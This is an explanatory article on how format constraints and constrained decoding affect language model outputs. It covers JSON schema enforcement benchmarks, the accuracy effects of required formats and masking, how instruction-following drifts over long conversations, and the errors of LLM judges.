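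Some exclusions are also workarounds for when nothing enforces the output format. Mao and colleagues tested one such instruction, "Do not provide any other output text beyond the JSON string". Adding it raised the share of replies containing only JSON from 40% to 100% for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, and from 87% to 100% for GPT-4o.

That result rests on only 15 prompts per model, and 15 successes out of 15 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 18%. The team also accepted replies wrapped in code-block marks, which it found in a sixth of cases. A standard JSON reader would reject those marks just as it rejects "Here's a fun quiz for you!" A developer who uses schema enforcement can leave the sentence out of the prompt.

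Word counts make up another 10.5% of the constraints in the templates. Inclusions, which tell the model what to cover, make up 35.6%, but they were among the rarest requests in the survey, with three cases. This may again be partly because the question used the word "constrain".

### The survey's categories in use

For the *PROMPTEVALS* dataset (2025), Vir, Shankar and colleagues took 2,087 prompt templates that developers had shared on a public hub and produced 12,623 criteria for judging the output. Structured output is a prominent type among the criteria, but this isn't independent support for the survey. GPT-4o wrote the criteria after receiving the survey's six categories and an instruction to fit each criterion into one of them, so a need outside those categories had little chance of appearing.

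The dataset shows that the categories are practical to use. When the researchers checked the final lists for 200 templates, they added fewer than 0.02 criteria per list on average and removed fewer than 0.2. Reviewers who start from a finished list may overlook what is missing, so these figures probably make the lists look somewhat better than they are.

Casual users, whom the survey left out, state constraints too. To build a test called *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,446 constraints from a set of a million real chatbot conversations recorded in 2023. People asked for snarky replies, text without pronouns, and deliberate grammar mistakes. The researchers excluded constraints on content and kept only those that apply to many tasks, that models don't meet by default, and that different judges assess consistently. Because of this selection, the collection can't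 show how often casual users want each kind of constraint, but it does show that their requests go well beyond the formats a program needs.

### Which schemas the tools can enforce

Constrained decoding can guarantee that output fits a schema only if the software supports that schema. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, assembled 9,558 real schemas from public code, programming interfaces and configuration files, and tried six systems on most of them. A system passed if it accepted the schema and its output fitted it. The table shows the pass rates for four of the systems and for a small model without enforcement.

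| Schemas | No enforcement | Guidance | XGrammar | Outlines | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 96% | 93% | 95% | 89% |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65% | 86% | 79% | 59% | 29% |
| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 38% | 69% | 52% | 29% | 12% |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13% | 41% | 28% | 3% | 9% |

The open-source tools (Guidance, XGrammar and Outlines) all ran with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, while OpenAI's system used the company's own models, so the last column isn't strictly comparable. Guidance did best overall, though the benchmark's code is published under the Guidance project's own account.

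OpenAI's scores were low mainly because its system supported only part of the JSON schema language and refused most of the larger schemas. When it accepted a schema from these four groups, the output complied at least 92% of the time. Refusals are less serious than noncompliant output because the developer gets an error immediately and can simplify the schema.

A tool that accepts too much causes more trouble than one that accepts too little. On the official test suite for JSON Schema, which has 45 categories of features, XGrammar allowed at least one invalid output in 38 categories, compared with one category for Guidance. Some of XGrammar's passes in the table may therefore be cases where the model got the format right unaided. Outlines often exceeded the 40-second limit, which is consistent with the slow preparation that Koo and colleagues had measured.

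These results are for software from early 2025, and companies have extended their support since. The schemas tested were also much larger than most of the survey's examples, such as the quiz, which has three fields and which any of these systems should handle.

Enforcing constraints can also make generation faster. In the main speed test, Guidance took about 6 to 9 milliseconds per token, compared with 15 to 17 for the same model without constraints. It can skip generation steps where the schema allows only one continuation, such as in the middle of a required field name.

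### Whether a required format makes answers worse

Geng and colleagues found that enforcing a JSON format did not make Llama 3.1 8B less accurate on three reasoning tasks. They asked for one field for the reasoning and another for the answer. On school-level maths problems, the model scored 80.1% without enforcement and between 81.6% and 83.8% with it, depending on the enforcement tool. But both conditions asked for JSON, so the experiment measured only the effect of enforcing the format, and asking for it might already have lowered accuracy.

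In *The Format Tax* (2026), Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick separated the two effects. They tested ten models on competition maths, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing tasks. Each model answered with no required format, in JSON, and in three other markup formats (XML, Markdown and LaTeX). For the reasoning tasks, they ran the same format-requesting prompts with and without masking.

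Six of the models were open, meaning that anyone can download them: two Qwen3 models, two OLMo models, SmolLM3 and Nemotron 3 Nano. Their average accuracy on the reasoning tasks was:

- 61.5% when they answered freely
- 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format
- 55.7% when masking also enforced it

Nearly three-quarters of the loss came from the request alone. Masking raised the share of replies in the correct format from 55.7% to 92.2%, but it didn't make the answers more accurate.

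The models may lose accuracy because they reason less when they have to follow a format. About 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the unconstrained ones. Correct answers were also most likely to become wrong when the format changed their length the most, whether it made them shorter or longer.

Asking for LaTeX also lowered the quality of writing, as judged by GPT-5.2, by 4.8 to 15.7 points out of 100 across five models. Lee and colleagues suspected that the markup alone might have lowered the scores, so they removed it and had the text judged again, but the scores hardly changed.

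Newer commercial models mostly did not show this loss. GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better on average when the prompt asked for a format than when they answered freely, but the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. All four are small or fast versions, and stronger models have appeared since, so the findings for the open models may not apply to the best systems of late 2026.

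The one large exception was GPT-5.4 nano, whose accuracy fell by 59 points when masking forced it to write its maths answers in XML. It often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which is valid XML but doesn't answer the question. This problem did not occur with JSON, and Lee and colleagues think the model's training had concentrated on that format.

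### Where the two studies of masking disagree

In October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues revisited the question in *Constrained Decoding*. They tested eleven open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and SmolLM families, with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The tasks included school maths, problems from the 2026 AIME competition, and joining the last letters of a list of names, so that "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives "nrdn".

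They too blame most of the apparent damage on comparisons between different prompts and output formats. With the prompt and expected format held constant, masking matched or improved accuracy. They also give a proof for the final answer. Suppose the reasoning is already written and the constraint permits the correct answer. Then:

```
P(correct, with masking) = P(correct, without masking) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)
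```

Each Z is the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens at one step on the way to the correct answer. No Z can exceed 1, so the division can't make the correct answer less likely. In the film review example, the permitted labels had a total probability of 0.50, so masking doubled the probability of "Negative" from 0.15 to 0.30.

Yet in that same example, masking lowered the share of replies that called the review negative from 65% to 30%. Both calculations are correct, because the proof counts any answer outside the required format as wrong, including "Sure, this review is negative." Masking therefore improves the results for a program that can read only the label, but worsens them for a person who could have read the sentence.

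The same difference in scoring helps explain why the two studies differ on the value of masking. When a reply broke the format, Lee and colleagues still searched it for an answer, so following the format added little to the score. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer they couldn't extract as wrong, which is closer to what happens in an application such as the quiz. Besides enforcing a format, their masking applied what they call validity constraints, which rule out answers of the wrong type or length. These constraints gave the most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%.

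One of their tests isolates this effect. A model first reasoned about the last-letter task in ordinary language, and a second model then extracted the answer. The reasoning was the same whether or not the second step used masking. Masking that step improved accuracy for all six models compared, by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points.

The proof doesn't cover constraints on the reasoning itself. A constraint that cuts good reasoning short can do harm, which is probably what happened to GPT-5.4 nano. Its XML format covered the reasoning as well as the answer, and its replies shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90.

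The practical advice from both studies is much the same: the model should reason first and format its answer afterwards. When Lee and colleagues had the open models answer freely and then convert the answer in a second request, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in only two. This roughly doubles the number of tokens. Letting the model reason before answering within a single request helped in 43 comparisons but hurt in 11, and it didn't restore performance on the writing tasks. The extra step may not be worthwhile for short labels or simple extractions, which need little reasoning.

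### Constraints that no schema can enforce

Even with the best of these methods, a model can give a wrong answer in the right format. Qwen3.5 9B reached 89.9% on the last-letter task with both kinds of constraint, so about one answer in ten was still wrong. The survey's respondents also wanted models to be truthful, stay on a topic and keep to a tone, and developers still have to rely on the prompt for most of this.

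A constraint in a prompt can also lose its effect as a conversation continues. Canaverde and colleagues simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each and checked every reply against the constraints that applied at that point. They tested ten open models, including Qwen3 235B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-oss 120B, and one commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

| Constraints in force | Average fall in accuracy, first to last turn | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
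|---|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three, given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Up to three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |

Gemini did best, but with three constraints it still ended below 60%. It is a lightweight model from March 2026, so the leading models of late 2026 may well do better. The test also mixes style constraints with simple formal ones, such as a word limit, and doesn't measure truthfulness.

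When a new constraint replaced the old one, accuracy returned to about its starting level, then fell again. This suggests that the models were able to follow the constraints but did so less reliably as the conversation grew. An application could repeat the constraints with every message, although Canaverde and colleagues didn't test this.

Another option is to check the output after the model has written it and try again if it fails. Vir and colleagues collected criteria for this purpose. A program can count words, but a vaguer criterion such as "professional tone" needs a second language model as judge, which makes mistakes of its own.

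SEQUOR's judge, GPT-oss 120B, wrongly failed 11.5% of replies that were meant to obey a constraint, but wrongly passed only 0.7% of those meant to break one. If its errors were independent, a reply that obeyed all three of its constraints would pass all three checks only about 69% of the time. In the last row of the table, the number of checks grows during the conversation, so some of the fall may come from the judge. The number stays the same in the first two rows, so added checks can't explain the decline there.

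This is a fairly good kind of error for a developer to have, because a false alarm requires one more request, while a missed violation reaches the user. But the models that produced the test violations had been told to break the rule, and a bot that drifts off its topic by accident may be harder to catch.
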